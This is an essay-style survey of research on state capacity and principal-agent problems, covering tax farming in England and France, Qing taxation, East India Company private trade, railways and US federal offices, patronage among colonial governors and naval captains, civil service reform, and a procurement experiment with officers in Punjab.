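Elizabeth I of England began farming out her customs in 1568. A 1576 letter to her treasurer explained that she was waiting for all the offers so that she could choose the highest. *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) reports that historians agree she got more money this way than from direct collection. Yet after 1600 both the English and French crowns replaced competing farmers with a single syndicate. In a numerical example, this change costs the state 20 a year.

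Johnson and Koyama explain this by kings' need for loans. A tax farmer could lend the king money against the next year's payment. But if other bidders would pay nearly as much for the same lease, the king could keep the loan, cancel the lease and sell it again. French kings did this often, and only a third of the leases they granted between 1598 and 1655 ran their full term. Farmers who expect this won't lend much.

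A syndicate that includes all the experienced collectors is in a stronger position. Suppose it pays the king 80 a year and lends him 50, while inexperienced royal officials would bring him only 70 a year. If he defaults, he keeps the 50 but loses 10 every year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that lost revenue is worth 100 to him now, so he repays. This works only if the syndicate sticks together. In *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*, Johnson and Balla argue that French tax farmers managed to organise against their king, whereas Ottoman tax farmers found it too difficult.

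In 1604 the English crown combined its main customs duties into one Great Farm. By the 1630s Charles I was borrowing several years' payments in advance from the syndicate that held the farm. The crown valued these loans, so it didn't press the syndicate for the highest possible price. France merged its tax farms in stages and put them under one company, the General Farm, in 1681.

Johnson and Koyama argue that these syndicates helped bring about their own replacement. Once a king no longer uses auctions to find the cheapest collector, he has more reason to make collection easier everywhere, for example by imposing common weights and measures. But this also makes it easier for him to do without the syndicate. If royal officials can bring in 77 instead of 70, cheating costs him only 3 a year, which is worth 30, so he does better to keep the 50.

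England already had more uniform taxes and laws than France, and its tax-farming syndicates broke down first. Charles II's government cancelled the customs contract in 1671 and took over the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, in 1683. It doesn't seem to have planned this. Historians partly blame a quarrel between a minister and the head of the new customs syndicate, and other ministers spent the 1670s trying to negotiate a new deal with the tax farmers.

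The French crown found its syndicate much harder to remove. In October 1783 the finance minister, d'Ormesson, cancelled the General Farm's lease. Holders of the Farm's notes immediately demanded repayment of 30 million livres, and its members warned Louis XVI that if they defaulted, his own credit would suffer. Within days the king dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease. The Farm survived until the revolutionaries abolished it in 1790. They executed 28 of the tax farmers in 1794.

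Johnson and Koyama argue that syndicates encouraged standardisation, and as evidence they count French royal edicts that limited local lords' control over courts, tolls and measures. The number of edicts jumped after 1559 and again after 1661, when the crown was merging its tax farms. The timing is consistent with their argument, but edicts record only what the crown ordered, and Louis XIV had other reasons to weaken the nobility.

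The Dutch Republic and Spain provide a better test of the role of loans in Johnson and Koyama's model. Both could borrow from people other than tax farmers, and both kept competitive auctions, as the model predicts. Dutch contracts usually covered one district for six months or a year. The seventeenth-century Dutch tax system was also the most effective in Europe, so tax farming doesn't by itself show that a state is weak.

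### The excise, and other reasons for England's revenue

John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* describes how England's excise checked its officers' work. Officers measured brewers' vats on regular rounds and recorded the results. A supervisor then measured some of the same vats without warning and compared the figures. Officers had to know arithmetic, and the excise moved them between districts to keep them from becoming too friendly with the brewers. The excise's staff grew from about 1,200 in 1690 to about 4,900 in the early 1780s.

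The customs service also moved to direct collection, but it still depended more on patronage, and some of its office-holders paid deputies to do the work. Its task was also harder, because supervisors could check a vat by measuring it again but had no way to measure cargo that smugglers had already landed. Paying collectors a salary was therefore not enough to make tax administration efficient.

*Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005) credits the move to direct collection with a dramatic improvement in English public finances, compared with both the old system and France. British taxes rose from 3 per cent of national income in 1688 to 18 per cent in 1810. However, at least three other changes could explain much of this:

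- War gave governments a reason to raise taxes and taxpayers a reason to accept them. France fought many of the same wars without a similar improvement, so war can't be the whole explanation, but it may have mattered more in combination with the other two.
- After 1688 Parliament controlled spending and guaranteed the government's loans. This made lenders other than tax farmers willing to lend on a large scale. It came too late to explain the changes of 1671 and 1683, as Johnson and Koyama point out, but it could explain much of the later growth.
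- Commerce gave England more to tax, and much of its trade passed through London, where a small number of officials could watch it.

England and France differed in all these ways, and in others such as geography. A history of the two countries can show that direct collection came before Parliament's financial reforms, but not how much revenue direct collection added.

### Qing China and the cost of distance

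China had a salaried bureaucracy long before England did, but its last dynasty, the Qing (1644–1911), collected very little tax. Frog in Well's *Qing Taxation* (2023) gives the legal historian Taisu Zhang's estimates of state revenue as a share of the economy. They are 1–2 per cent for Qing China, 5 per cent for the Ming dynasty before it, 6–7 per cent for tsarist Russia, 10–15 per cent for England and 15–20 per cent for Japan.

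*Size and dynastic decline* (Sng, 2014) argues that China's size was one reason local officials could overcharge taxpayers. Beijing gave each county a tax quota but couldn't track what every household owed. The county magistrate could therefore add a little to each bill, or demand copper coins instead of silver at a bad exchange rate. He usually took the money from commoners, because the local gentry could complain to his superiors. One estimate for the early nineteenth century puts his average extra income at 30,000 taels of silver a year, when his official pay was at most about 2,300.

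The emperor risked a revolt if peasants lost too much to taxes and magistrates' extortion combined. Suppose peasants revolt if they lose more than 30 per cent of their income. Near Beijing, where magistrates dare to extort only 10 per cent, the emperor can tax 20 per cent. In a distant province where magistrates extort 20 per cent, he can tax only 10 per cent.

Economic growth can make the problem worse. If the income of the province near Beijing doubles from 100 to 200, its magistrates have more to gain from extortion. If they now take 22 per cent, the emperor has to cut his tax to 8 per cent, and his revenue falls from 20 to 16.

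In a draft of the article, Sng (2011) tested the argument with data from around 1820. Places further from Beijing paid less land tax per head and had fewer counties for their area, even after he adjusted for population density. The number of counties didn't fall in the same way with distance from two former capitals, Kaifeng and Nanjing, so the Qing probably didn't just inherit the pattern. He also found that tax revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 per cent of the population in 1685 but only 2.3 per cent in 1848. Most of that decline came before the Opium War with Britain, so foreign attacks can't have started it.

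The evidence that extortion grew over the same period is anecdotal, as Sng acknowledges. Distance is also an indirect measure of monitoring, because remote provinces differed from those near the capital in climate, crops and much else. Researchers studying other countries have used the spread of railways to measure monitoring costs more directly.

### A promise the emperor could not make

*The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2017) argues that an emperor who tried to stop extortion by paying his officials well couldn't credibly promise to let them keep the money. No parliament or independent court could stop him from taking it back in a crisis.

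Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a crisis in which the emperor will seize whatever income he can find. An open salary of 60 is worth 30 to the official. An open salary of 20 with another 40 in hidden takings is worth 10 + 40 = 50. The emperor can therefore keep officials loyal more cheaply by paying them little and letting them collect money that he can't trace. But he has to keep the official tax low, so that peasants can pay the hidden one without revolting.

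This would make poor monitoring useful to the emperor, because officials would trust him less if he became better at finding hidden income. In Sng's account, the emperor wants to monitor his officials but can't afford to, whereas in *Paradox of Power*, another version of their paper, Ma and Rubin describe low investment in administration as a "conscious choice". Low Qing taxes are consistent with both accounts. An Econlib (2018) post made a related objection to a comparison between China and Japan, arguing that China wasn't necessarily unable to build up its ability to tax just because it didn't.

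From 1724 the Yongzheng emperor legalised some of the extra charges so that local governments would have an open source of income. According to Ma and Rubin, higher officials then diverted money meant for local use, and the government had largely abandoned the policy by the end of the century. The diversion supports their claim that income became less safe once it was visible. But Sng, citing the same historian as Ma and Rubin, Madeleine Zelin, blames inflation, which made the legal charges too small to cover local costs. If he is right, raising the charges along with prices might have saved the reform. The attempt also suggests that at least one emperor didn't see weak administration as an advantage.

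Some historians of China think both arguments give too little weight to ideas. In *The Ideological Foundations of Qing Taxation*, Taisu Zhang argues that the reasons for low taxes were "fundamentally ideological". The Ming dynasty had raised land taxes repeatedly before a peasant uprising overthrew it, and Qing officials took this as a warning. Meng Zhang's (2025) review notes that the book emphasizes agricultural taxes, which stagnated while other taxes roughly kept pace with the economy. A general inability to monitor officials doesn't easily explain that difference, although different officials collected some of the other taxes.

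Comparisons with other states also support the historians. According to *Fiscal Policy and Institutions in Imperial China*, the Qing state was probably the smallest, relative to its economy, of any dynasty since the Qin unified China in 221 BC. Earlier emperors also governed enormous territories without a parliament, so neither size nor unchecked power alone can explain why the Qing taxed so much less. Russia was larger and also autocratic, yet by Taisu Zhang's figures it collected at least three times as large a share of its economy in taxes as the Qing did.

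Sng, and Ma and Rubin, can reasonably reply that the ideology may have lasted because it suited the circumstances. Sng points out that the late Ming tax increases were moderate on average but fell heavily on the poor. An emperor who knew that any new tax would do the same had a practical reason to praise low taxes. The most plausible account is probably that the fall of the Ming made Qing rulers afraid to raise land taxes, and that their poor control over officials gave them good reason to stay afraid.

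### The East India companies

A letter from London took about six months to reach Bengal, so the directors of the English East India Company could wait more than a year for an answer. The Dutch East India Company had the same problem. Both companies paid most of their employees in Asia badly and knew that many traded on their own account.

The Dutch company supervised its trading posts through a governor-general and council in Batavia, now Jakarta. It mostly forbade private trade, but many employees smuggled goods. From the 1660s the English company increasingly let its employees trade between Asian ports for their own profit, while keeping most of the trade with Europe for itself.

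The economic historian Santhi Hejeebu argued in 2005 that this permission to trade privately helped the English company control its employees, because anyone it dismissed lost the right to trade as well as his salary. Suppose an employee with ten years left to serve can steal 100 from the company, with a 25 per cent chance of losing his job for it. If his salary is 10 a year more than he could earn elsewhere, his expected loss is only 25, so he steals. If private trade brings him another 40 a year, the job gives him 500 more over the ten years than he could earn elsewhere. His expected loss is then 125, so he stays honest, and the company has not had to raise his salary. The British navy similarly used the prospect of prize money and promotion to make its captains afraid of dismissal.

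Private trade also produced useful information. In a 2006 paper on the English company's voyages, Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman found that captains often made detours to trade for themselves, which linked ports into a network that the directors in London had not planned. But captains who were busy with their own cargo brought the company's home late.

The arrangement became much more harmful after 1757, when the company's victory at Plassey gave it control over Bengal. Its employees could use the company's power to avoid local duties and force weavers and merchants to accept bad prices. Like the tax farmer with a one-year lease, an employee who hoped to go home rich in a few years had little reason to care what happened to Bengal afterwards. From 1786 a new governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, paid the company's tax officials far higher salaries and banned them from private trade. If Ma and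 Rubin are right, a Qing emperor could not have copied this reform, because his officials would not have trusted him to let them keep the money.

The Dutch and English companies may each have chosen rules on private trade that suited their goods. The Dutch company obtained its nutmeg and cloves from a few islands that it controlled, which made central direction easier. The English company bought many varieties of Indian cloth, and its buyers had to judge quality and price on the spot. Their histories therefore don't show that tolerating private trade was generally better than forbidding it. The Dutch company, which forbade it, was the larger and more successful of the two for most of the seventeenth century. Its collapse in the 1790s isn't clear evidence against the ban, because it had lost many ships and cargoes in a war with Britain the decade before.

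## Statistical studies of historical personnel records

Sng measured the difficulty of monitoring Chinese officials by their distance from Beijing. That distance is fixed, but a railway can shorten the travel time to the capital, which lets researchers compare the same place before and after the railway opened. They also need records of which officials worked where, which some governments printed for decades.

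### Railways and the American federal government

From 1817 the US government published a register every two years listing each employee's name, job, pay, birthplace and workplace. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, digitised the almost 16,000 pages of the volumes up to 1905. They counted 917 employees in 1817, 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. Until 1859 only about 15 per cent of counties had a federal employee, but by 1905 about 60 per cent did.

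These figures leave out the army, the courts and the Post Office, which was the largest civilian department. A county whose only federal employee was a postmaster therefore counts as having no federal presence.

For much of the nineteenth century, the federal government could hardly supervise the people it employed outside Washington. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight district appraisers to inspect customs houses. Mastrorocco and Teso calculate that an appraiser in the median district needed 148 hours of non-stop travel to visit every office and report back. They estimate that the railways of 1890 would have roughly halved that time. Inspectors from the Land Office, which sold public land, usually visited each branch once a year. Politicians therefore relied on people they trusted. In 1851 Daniel Webster, then secretary of state, asked a correspondent to suggest a port official who would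 be "a firm and energetic friend to the present Administration".

Mastrorocco and Teso regard this as patrimonial administration in Weber's sense, and argue that it kept the government small because politicians have a limited number of friends to appoint. If no friend is available for a distant post, and monitoring a stranger there would cost more than the office brings in, the government doesn't open the office. Cheaper monitoring should therefore lead to offices in more places and less reliance on friends.

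### Separating monitoring from economic growth

Railways also brought trade and settlers, which gave the government more to tax and more reasons to open an office. The main difficulty is separating this effect from their effect on monitoring.

Mastrorocco and Teso first worked out the fastest route from Washington to the centre of each county in each decade, by stagecoach, water and rail. Compared with 1820, the average journey took about 45 per cent less time by 1860 and about 70 per cent less by 1900. (They give these declines as 60 and 120 per cent because they measure them in logarithms.) They then estimated an equation of the form

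y = county effect + year effect + β × log(travel time) + controls,

where y is 1 if the county has a federal employee in that year and 0 if it doesn't. The county effect removes everything permanent about a county. The year effect removes anything that happened to the whole country at once, such as the Civil War's general boost to the federal government.

The most important controls are the length of railway track inside the county and its market access, which measures how cheaply it can trade with other counties, giving more weight to populous ones. With both held constant, the remaining changes in travel time come from track laid elsewhere that happened to shorten the route to Washington more than it improved trade. For example, neither Adams nor Medina county in Ohio got a railway between 1840 and 1860, and their market access improved by almost the same amount. But in the 1840s, travel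 time to Washington fell by 20 per cent from Medina and only 4 per cent from Adams. In the 1850s, it fell by 48 per cent from Adams and 33 per cent from Medina.

β is −0.219 without these controls and −0.122 with them, so almost half of the original association seems to reflect the railways' economic effects. Adding controls for population, manufacturing, immigration, Civil War damage and natural resources barely changes it, to −0.120. With this last estimate, halving the travel time raises the chance of a federal presence by 0.120 × log 2, or about 8 percentage points, compared with an average of 31 per cent over the whole period.

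Mastrorocco and Teso use this estimate to calculate what would have happened if travel times had stayed at their 1820 level. The share of counties with a federal presence would have been 7.3 percentage points lower in the 1860s and 14.5 points lower by 1900. The later figure amounts to about 400 counties, or 24 per cent of those that had a federal presence in 1905. Since the share rose by about 45 points, faster travel accounts for perhaps a third of the rise. The estimate of β has a standard error of 0.035, so a reasonable range for the 14.5-point figure is about 6 to 23 points.

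Mastrorocco and Teso tested whether Washington mattered as the seat of government or as a place to do business by also controlling for travel times to New York, Boston, Philadelphia, New Orleans, Chicago, San Francisco, St Louis and Cincinnati. With the other controls in place, travel time to Washington still predicted a federal presence, while none of the added travel times did. This is good evidence that Washington mattered as the seat of government, though it can't exclude the influence of Baltimore, a large port so close to Washington that the two journeys are nearly the same. But if closeness to a large eastern port were the explanation, New York and Philadelphia should have shown an effect too.

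Mastrorocco and Teso also find that counties with a faster journey to Washington developed larger manufacturing firms and became more urban. They suggest that better monitoring may have reduced corruption and so helped local business. But the same result would appear if travel time to Washington were correlated with economic growth that the market access measure did not capture, and this would weaken their main finding. Controlling for population, manufacturing and urbanisation hardly changes the main estimate, which offers some reassurance.

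### Taxes, managers and trust

Even if faster travel brought in the government, it might have done so only by making it easier for officials to ask Washington for help. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that this could be part of the explanation. To test whether monitoring also mattered, they looked at where faster travel had the largest effect.

Halving the journey to Washington raises the chance that a county has a tax office, mostly for customs or the excise on tobacco and liquor, by about 18 percentage points. It has no clear effect on the presence of the War and Navy departments or of the Interior Department. Tax officials had more chances to cheat than employees whose output others could see, because officials in Washington couldn't easily tell how much a cargo was worth. The effect on tax offices is larger than the effect on having any federal employee, which suggests that many of the new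 tax offices opened in counties where other federal employees already worked.

Faster travel also brought more managers and clerks to a county, but had no clear effect on the number of labourers, engineers and other non-clerical staff. The government often paid these workers by the day or by the piece, which made their work easier to check.

The result on managers best distinguishes the two explanations. In a model without agency problems, a local manager's purpose is to settle difficult cases without referring them to Washington. Suppose that referring a port's difficult cases costs 15 a year by stagecoach and 6 by train, while a manager who can settle them locally costs 10. The government should employ the manager only until the railway arrives.

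Agency problems can reverse the result. Suppose a manager's decisions are worth 20 a year to the government, but he will steal 30 unless an inspector visits. A visit costs 25 by stagecoach and 10 by train. While inspectors travel by stagecoach, he isn't worth appointing, with or without inspection. Once they can take the train, the government gains 10 by appointing him.

Mastrorocco and Teso compared counties with the same number of federal employees and found that halving the journey raised the chance of having at least one manager by about 10 percentage points, from an average of 32 per cent. The model without agency problems predicts the opposite. The finding fits Dessein's result that a principal delegates more when her conflict with the agent is smaller, if inspection keeps the manager's conduct closer to what the principal wants.

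However, they identified managers by job title, and the chief of a local office may still have had to refer every difficult case to Washington. Agencies may also have put regional offices in well-connected towns for convenience, and those offices would have needed a chief whether or not anyone inspected him. The controls for track and market access reduce this second problem but probably don't remove it.

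The registers also show signs of patrimonial administration. In the average county, 61 per cent of managers and clerks left their office within two years. Halving the journey lowers this share by about 7 percentage points but doesn't clearly change turnover among other staff. Halving the journey also lowers the share of employees who have the same surname as a colleague in their office by about 3 points, a large drop given the average of 4 per cent. Surnames are a crude measure of personal ties, since they miss sons-in-law and most friends.

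The hiring of Southerners provides another test of whether monitoring replaced trust. After the Civil War, the federal government presumably trusted people from the former Confederate states less, and it employed far fewer of them relative to population. In this period, halving a county's journey to Washington raised the Southern share of its federal employees by about 11 percentage points. The pre-war estimate is zero, which would fit the idea that monitoring replaced trust, but it is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size, so the contrast is only suggestive.

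The results on turnover, surnames, Southerners and having at least one manager come only from counties that had federal employees. Faster travel brought the government into new counties, so some of the apparent change in organisation could come from differences between new offices and old ones.

The evidence on monitoring is also indirect, because the registers don't show whether inspectors came more often or found less money missing after the railway arrived. Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the research, mentions similar results for the spread of the telegraph. A telegram can carry a question or an order, but an inspector still has to travel to count the money in the safe, so communication explains the telegraph result at least as well as monitoring does. The pattern across taxes, managers and turnover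 is hard to explain without agency problems, but easier communication probably contributed too.

### Connected governors in the British Empire

Mastrorocco and Teso could observe whom the government employed and where, but not how well those people did their jobs. Records from the British Empire are better for measuring performance, because colonies had to report their revenue every year and cover most of their own costs.

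*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2018) uses these records to study colonial governors between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, could appoint whomever he liked. A reform that year put appointments under an independent board. A draft of the paper (Xu, 2017) covers 456 governors and 70 colonies. Xu treats a governor as connected to the minister if, for instance, they shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university.

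Ministers changed about every three years, while governors served fixed six-year terms, so a governor might begin his term under an old schoolmate and finish it under a stranger. Xu could therefore compare the same governor, in the same colony, when he was connected to the minister and when he was not. Simply comparing connected governors with unconnected ones would be misleading, since the two groups may have differed in ability or governed different kinds of colonies.

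Before 1930, a governor earned about 10 per cent more when he had a connection to the minister. Each post had a fixed salary, so he earned more by getting a better-paid colony, typically one that was larger and closer to London. But in the same colony, he raised about 4 per cent less revenue a year when he had a connection. Most of the loss was in customs duties, from which connected governors granted more exemptions. Xu writes in *The costs of public sector patronage*, published by Microeconomic Insights, that the exemptions mainly benefited the settler elite. Investment also fell. In the 2017 draft, Xu found signs of more social unrest and fewer public awards for governors while they had connections. After 1930, the differences in pay and revenue disappeared.

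The likely explanation is that a governor with a friend in London worried less about his next appointment, so he was freer to please the settlers. The minister may also have examined a friend's proposals less closely. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the governor would then have had more real authority under the same formal rules, and used it for ends London didn't share. The revenue figures aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

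Xu measures performance as the Colonial Office saw it, but most of the colony's inhabitants probably lost from the lower taxes too, because the benefit went largely to settlers while investment in public works fell. Otherwise, lower taxes might not have hurt the people who paid them, since inhabitants had little say in how the government spent the money.

The 1930 reform is a less convincing natural experiment than the changes of minister, because it applied everywhere at once, just as the Depression was disrupting trade and customs revenue. Xu compares connected with unconnected governors in the same period, so a fall in revenue common to both groups doesn't affect the result. But if the Depression left governors less room to grant exemptions, the gap between the groups might have closed without the reform.

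*The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu 2019) reports that countries that had more patronage governors collect less tax today. The 2017 draft estimated that each additional year under a connected governor before 1930 reduces annual tax revenue today by 0.7 per cent of national income. Ten additional years would therefore reduce it by 7 per cent of national income. That seems implausibly large, and the comparison rests on a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways. The evidence on governors' conduct in office is much stronger.

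### Connected captains in the Royal Navy

Patronage was at least as common in the Royal Navy. Nelson first went to sea under his uncle, who later presided over the board that examined him for lieutenant. Two years after passing the exam, Nelson was a post-captain, the rank at which officers took command of larger warships. This was the decisive promotion because captains advanced by seniority from then on.

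Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, asked whether such promotions made the navy better or worse. In their model, an admiral knows more about his relatives than about other officers, but may also favour them. Suppose the average officer has an ability of 2, and half of the variation in officers' records is luck. If a stranger's record is 6, the admiral's best guess at his ability is 4. If the admiral's nephew has the same record and the admiral knows that luck played no part in it, his best guess is 6. For a record of 0, the guesses would be 1 for the stranger and 0 for the nephew. An admiral who cares only about ability therefore rewards a relative more than a stranger for a good record and penalises him more for a bad one. But if he values favouring his family as much as 3 points of ability, he'll promote a nephew with an ability of 1 ahead of a stranger whose ability he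 puts at 3.

The data cover 5,848 officers and 3,904 ships between 1690 and 1849. Voth and Xu counted an officer as connected if the family trees of the British elite linked him closely enough to one of the two men at the top of the navy. The men in these two posts were replaced regularly, usually for political reasons, so an officer could gain or lose a connection without doing anything.

An officer awaiting promotion to post-captain had an 8.3 per cent chance of getting it in a typical year. Each additional success or battle on his record raised this by about 5 percentage points on average, and by more if he had a connection. Losing a ship lowered his chances, also by more if he had a connection. The larger penalty supports the idea that admirals knew more about their relatives than about other officers, because simple favouritism would have made them more lenient with their relatives'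 failures.

The connected officers also did better after promotion. Voth and Xu compared 638 officers over the five years before and after they became post-captains. Officers with and without connections had similar records before promotion, but afterwards the connected ones had about 0.13 more captures, sinkings and battles a year, compared with an average of 0.18. They also received commands more often, but they still did better when only captains with a ship were compared. The difference remained after the admiral who had promoted them left office.

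Patrons might also have sent their relatives where victories were easy, so Voth and Xu examined battles in which many captains faced the same enemy fleet. Connected captains were 8 percentage points more likely to capture a ship, against an average likelihood of 14 per cent. Adjusting for a ship's position in the line hardly changed this result. In 172 duels between single ships, most of which began as chance meetings, connected captains won 23 percentage points more often. They lost about as often as others but had fewer indecisive fights, which suggests that they were less willing to break off.

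Incentives could explain this. A captain with powerful relatives may fight on because he expects them to protect him if he loses his ship, much like the army officers who need "freedom to fail". The results after patrons had left office count against this explanation, though an aristocratic captain would still have had other influential relatives. Among connected officers, those promoted by a relative also did better as captains than those whom a relative passed over and a later admiral promoted, which favours selection as the explanation.

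It is less clear how admirals got their private information. Voth and Xu counted an officer as connected if he was within 16 links of an admiral in the family tree, so many connected officers must have been distant cousins whom the admiral hardly knew. They found only 11 per cent of officers in the genealogies and treated the rest as unconnected. Their measure may partly reflect shared social circles, where admirals could ask about a young man's character.

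Naval families may also have produced better captains. *Legacy on Deck*, a separate working paper by Voth and Xu, found that the sons of naval officers captured a third more enemy ships than others. These sons may have learned the profession at home, which would make them good choices even for an admiral with no private information.

### Why the results differ

The two studies partly measure different things. Xu's 4 per cent is an effect on effort, because it compares the same governor with and without a friend in office. The main result on the navy concerns selection, because it compares different men after promotion. This difference does not fully reconcile the results. Patronage could lead to the selection of good people and still reduce their effort, but Xu's 2017 draft also found that it led to the selection of worse governors, and Voth and Xu found that captains fought better while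 they had a connection. Patronage therefore seems to have worsened both selection and effort among governors and improved both in the navy.

A more promising explanation is that admirals had more to lose than ministers from a bad appointment. An admiral could lose a ship or a battle through a poor captain, whereas a minister who expected to leave within about three years lost little if a distant colony collected less in customs. Differences within the navy support this explanation. Voth and Xu estimated how strongly each of 49 pairs of leaders rewarded merit and how strongly they favoured relatives. The relatives chosen by leaders who rewarded merit did especially well, while those chosen by leaders who favoured family did worse. In major wars, the Admiralty paid more attention to merit and less to family.

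The navy also limited the harm an admiral could do through patronage. An officer needed six years at sea and had to pass an examination to become a lieutenant, so patrons chose among competent seamen. After promotion, a captain was still subject to the navy's fighting rules and could still earn prize money, whoever his relatives were. A governor, by contrast, had a fixed salary and depended on the minister for his next colony, so the minister's friendship mattered more to him than good revenue figures.

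These explanations fit the facts, but the two organisations also differed in period, task and much else, and no study has tested them side by side. Voth and Xu show that connected captains did better than unconnected ones under the British navy's patronage system. They don't claim that patronage made the navy better than its rivals, because they have no comparable data on other navies, and their result doesn't show that patronage works better than a well-designed examination.

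### The Pendleton Act

The United States began to replace patronage with examinations through the Pendleton Civil Service Reform Act of 1883, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield. The act required competitive examinations for certain posts and forbade officials to dismiss people for refusing to contribute to a party. Outside Washington, it first applied only to customs districts and post offices with at least 50 employees, but later presidents extended it.

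The act can't have started the decline in turnover that Mastrorocco and Teso found, which began in the 1860s. When the presidency changed parties in 1861, 72 per cent of employees left. The figure was 55 per cent in 1869 and between 44 and 48 per cent in the changes from 1885 to 1893. But the act may still have had an additional effect in the offices it covered. Since it reached some offices earlier than others, researchers can compare them.

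In *Strengthening State Capacity* (2024), Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu found that post offices made fewer delivery errors and became more productive after civil service reform. The improvement was largest in election years, when unreformed offices lost many of their staff. Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez studied customs houses in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2024). They found that exams brought in employees with better professional backgrounds and reduced turnover, but didn't make revenue collection any cheaper.

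The nature of the work may explain part of the difference. A letter carrier who keeps his job learns his route and the names on it, so lower turnover should lead fairly directly to fewer mistakes. An experienced customs clerk may value cargo more accurately, but he may also know better how to take bribes. Customs revenue also depends on tariffs and the port's volume of trade, so a modest improvement in the staff's work could be hard to see.

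Moreira and Pérez report that customs districts also got around the reform by hiring more people into positions exempt from the examinations, which distorted the districts' hierarchies and pay. A politician who loses control over some jobs can still reward supporters with the others. Political appointees still headed the offices in both services, so their presence alone can't explain why the results differ.

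The act covered only about a dozen customs districts at first, whereas it eventually reached hundreds of post offices. With so few districts, a moderate improvement in customs could go undetected. The studies therefore don't show that examinations work for mail but not for taxes, though they do suggest that better-qualified staff and lower turnover don't guarantee better results.

The Pendleton Act changed how the government chose and dismissed its employees but did not change what they could decide. In Gailmard and Patty's model, secure tenure leads officials to acquire expertise only if they can also expect more discretion. Letter carriers could improve without that prospect, by staying long enough to learn the job. Neither result shows what would have happened if the reformed offices had also received more authority.

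### What personnel records leave out

Researchers usually have to infer an official's discretion from his title or rank, because personnel lists seldom record what he could decide on his own. A register may list two men as "chief clerk" even if one runs his office and the other forwards every decision to Washington. Registers also omit a patron's private advice and a subordinate's quiet refusal, although both affect who has real authority.

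The American registers also don't record why people left. A clerk who disappears between two volumes may have died, found better work, lost his job to a party supporter or gone to prison for theft. Lower turnover could mean that the government had stopped dismissing people for political reasons or for dishonesty. Mastrorocco and Teso can partly account for deaths, since adult life expectancy changed little over the century, but not for the other reasons.

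When records include results, they tend to be those the organisation itself counted. The navy recorded its captures more carefully than the merchant ships it brought home safely. The Colonial Office recorded customs revenue, but seldom recorded whether officials treated taxpayers fairly. An official who met his targets by bullying the public would look successful in these data. For the same reason, a reform that made officials more honest or considerate could appear to have achieved nothing.

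## Field experiments with civil servants

In a field experiment, a government can use a lottery to select some officials and change what they may decide for themselves, while the rest keep their existing rules. With enough officials, the two groups should differ on average only in their rules, so researchers can attribute a later difference in results to the rules. Most experiments inside organisations have varied how much people earn, and only a few have varied who makes decisions.

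### Buying supplies in Punjab

In the Pakistani province of Punjab, each government office has a procurement officer who buys its supplies. If a teacher asks for pens, the officer collects quotes, normally three, and orders from the cheapest vendor. But he can't pay until the district office of the Accountant General, a separate federal agency, has approved the paperwork. This auditor can ask for more documents while the vendor waits for his money. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020) reports that officers paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

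Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, describe an experiment with about 600 of these officers in 26 districts. When the researchers asked officers which mistakes would damage their careers, the officers named incomplete paperwork as a severe problem much more often than overpaying. The provincial government then assigned them at random to four groups:

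- The autonomy group received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, roughly a tenth of an average budget, to spend without prior approval. For other purchases, they received an official list of the documents the auditor could demand.
- The performance pay group competed for bonuses. A committee ranked them by value for money and gave the top 7.5 per cent two months' salary, the next 22.5 per cent one month's and the next 45 per cent half a month's.
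- A third group received both.
- A fourth group received neither.

An officer may pay less by buying lower-quality items, so the researchers studied only 25 standard goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products. Officers entered the features of each item in an online system, and survey teams visited offices at random to check the entries. The researchers then used the control group's purchases to estimate how much each feature adds to the price.

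Suppose that group pays 20 rupees for a basic pen and 30 per cent more for one with a metal tip, so the expected price of a metal-tipped pen is 26 rupees. An officer who pays 24 for a metal-tipped pen has done better than one who pays 22 for a basic pen, although he spent more. The researchers also adjusted for bulk discounts and compared offices within the same district and department. Three other ways of adjusting for an item's features gave similar results.

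Bandiera and colleagues recorded 21,183 purchases over two years. In the second year, when all the changes were in force, autonomy lowered prices by about 9 per cent. Prices were about 3 per cent lower with performance pay alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Neither change affected what offices bought or how much. The savings from autonomy would have paid for running five schools or 75 hospital beds. The researchers calculate that performance pay saved 1.45 rupees for every rupee of bonus, but this figure is as uncertain as the 3 per cent estimate it is based on.

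The comparison would exaggerate the benefit of autonomy if auditors who lost power over some offices had put more pressure on the others. The researchers checked for this and found that prices did not rise faster where an auditor had more autonomous offices.

### The monitor as a second agent

In a simple principal-agent model, a monitor shares the principal's aims and reports what he sees. Bandiera and colleagues instead treat him as a second agent with aims of his own. In their model, both the officer and the auditor can be good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt or merely lazy. They illustrate the model with the following prices for an item that no vendor would sell for less than 100:

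| | No prior approval | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good auditor restrains a bad officer, but a bad one raises prices no matter who the officer is, either by demanding a bribe for his approval or by delaying payment so long that vendors charge more. If the officer and the auditor are both corrupt, each takes a cut.

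If half the officers are bad, the average price is 111.5 without prior approval, 106.5 with a good auditor and 136.5 with a bad one. Because a bad auditor adds 25 to the price and a good one saves 5, prior approval lowers the average price only if fewer than one auditor in six is bad. If auditors are as likely as officers to be bad, prior approval never lowers the average price in this model. Bandiera and colleagues think that auditors and officers often are about equally likely to be bad, because they tend to come from the same culture and face the same temptations.

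The model also explains why performance pay might achieve little. If bonuses made every officer behave like a good one, the saving would be 6.5 under a good auditor but only 1.5 under a bad one, who takes most of what the officer saves.

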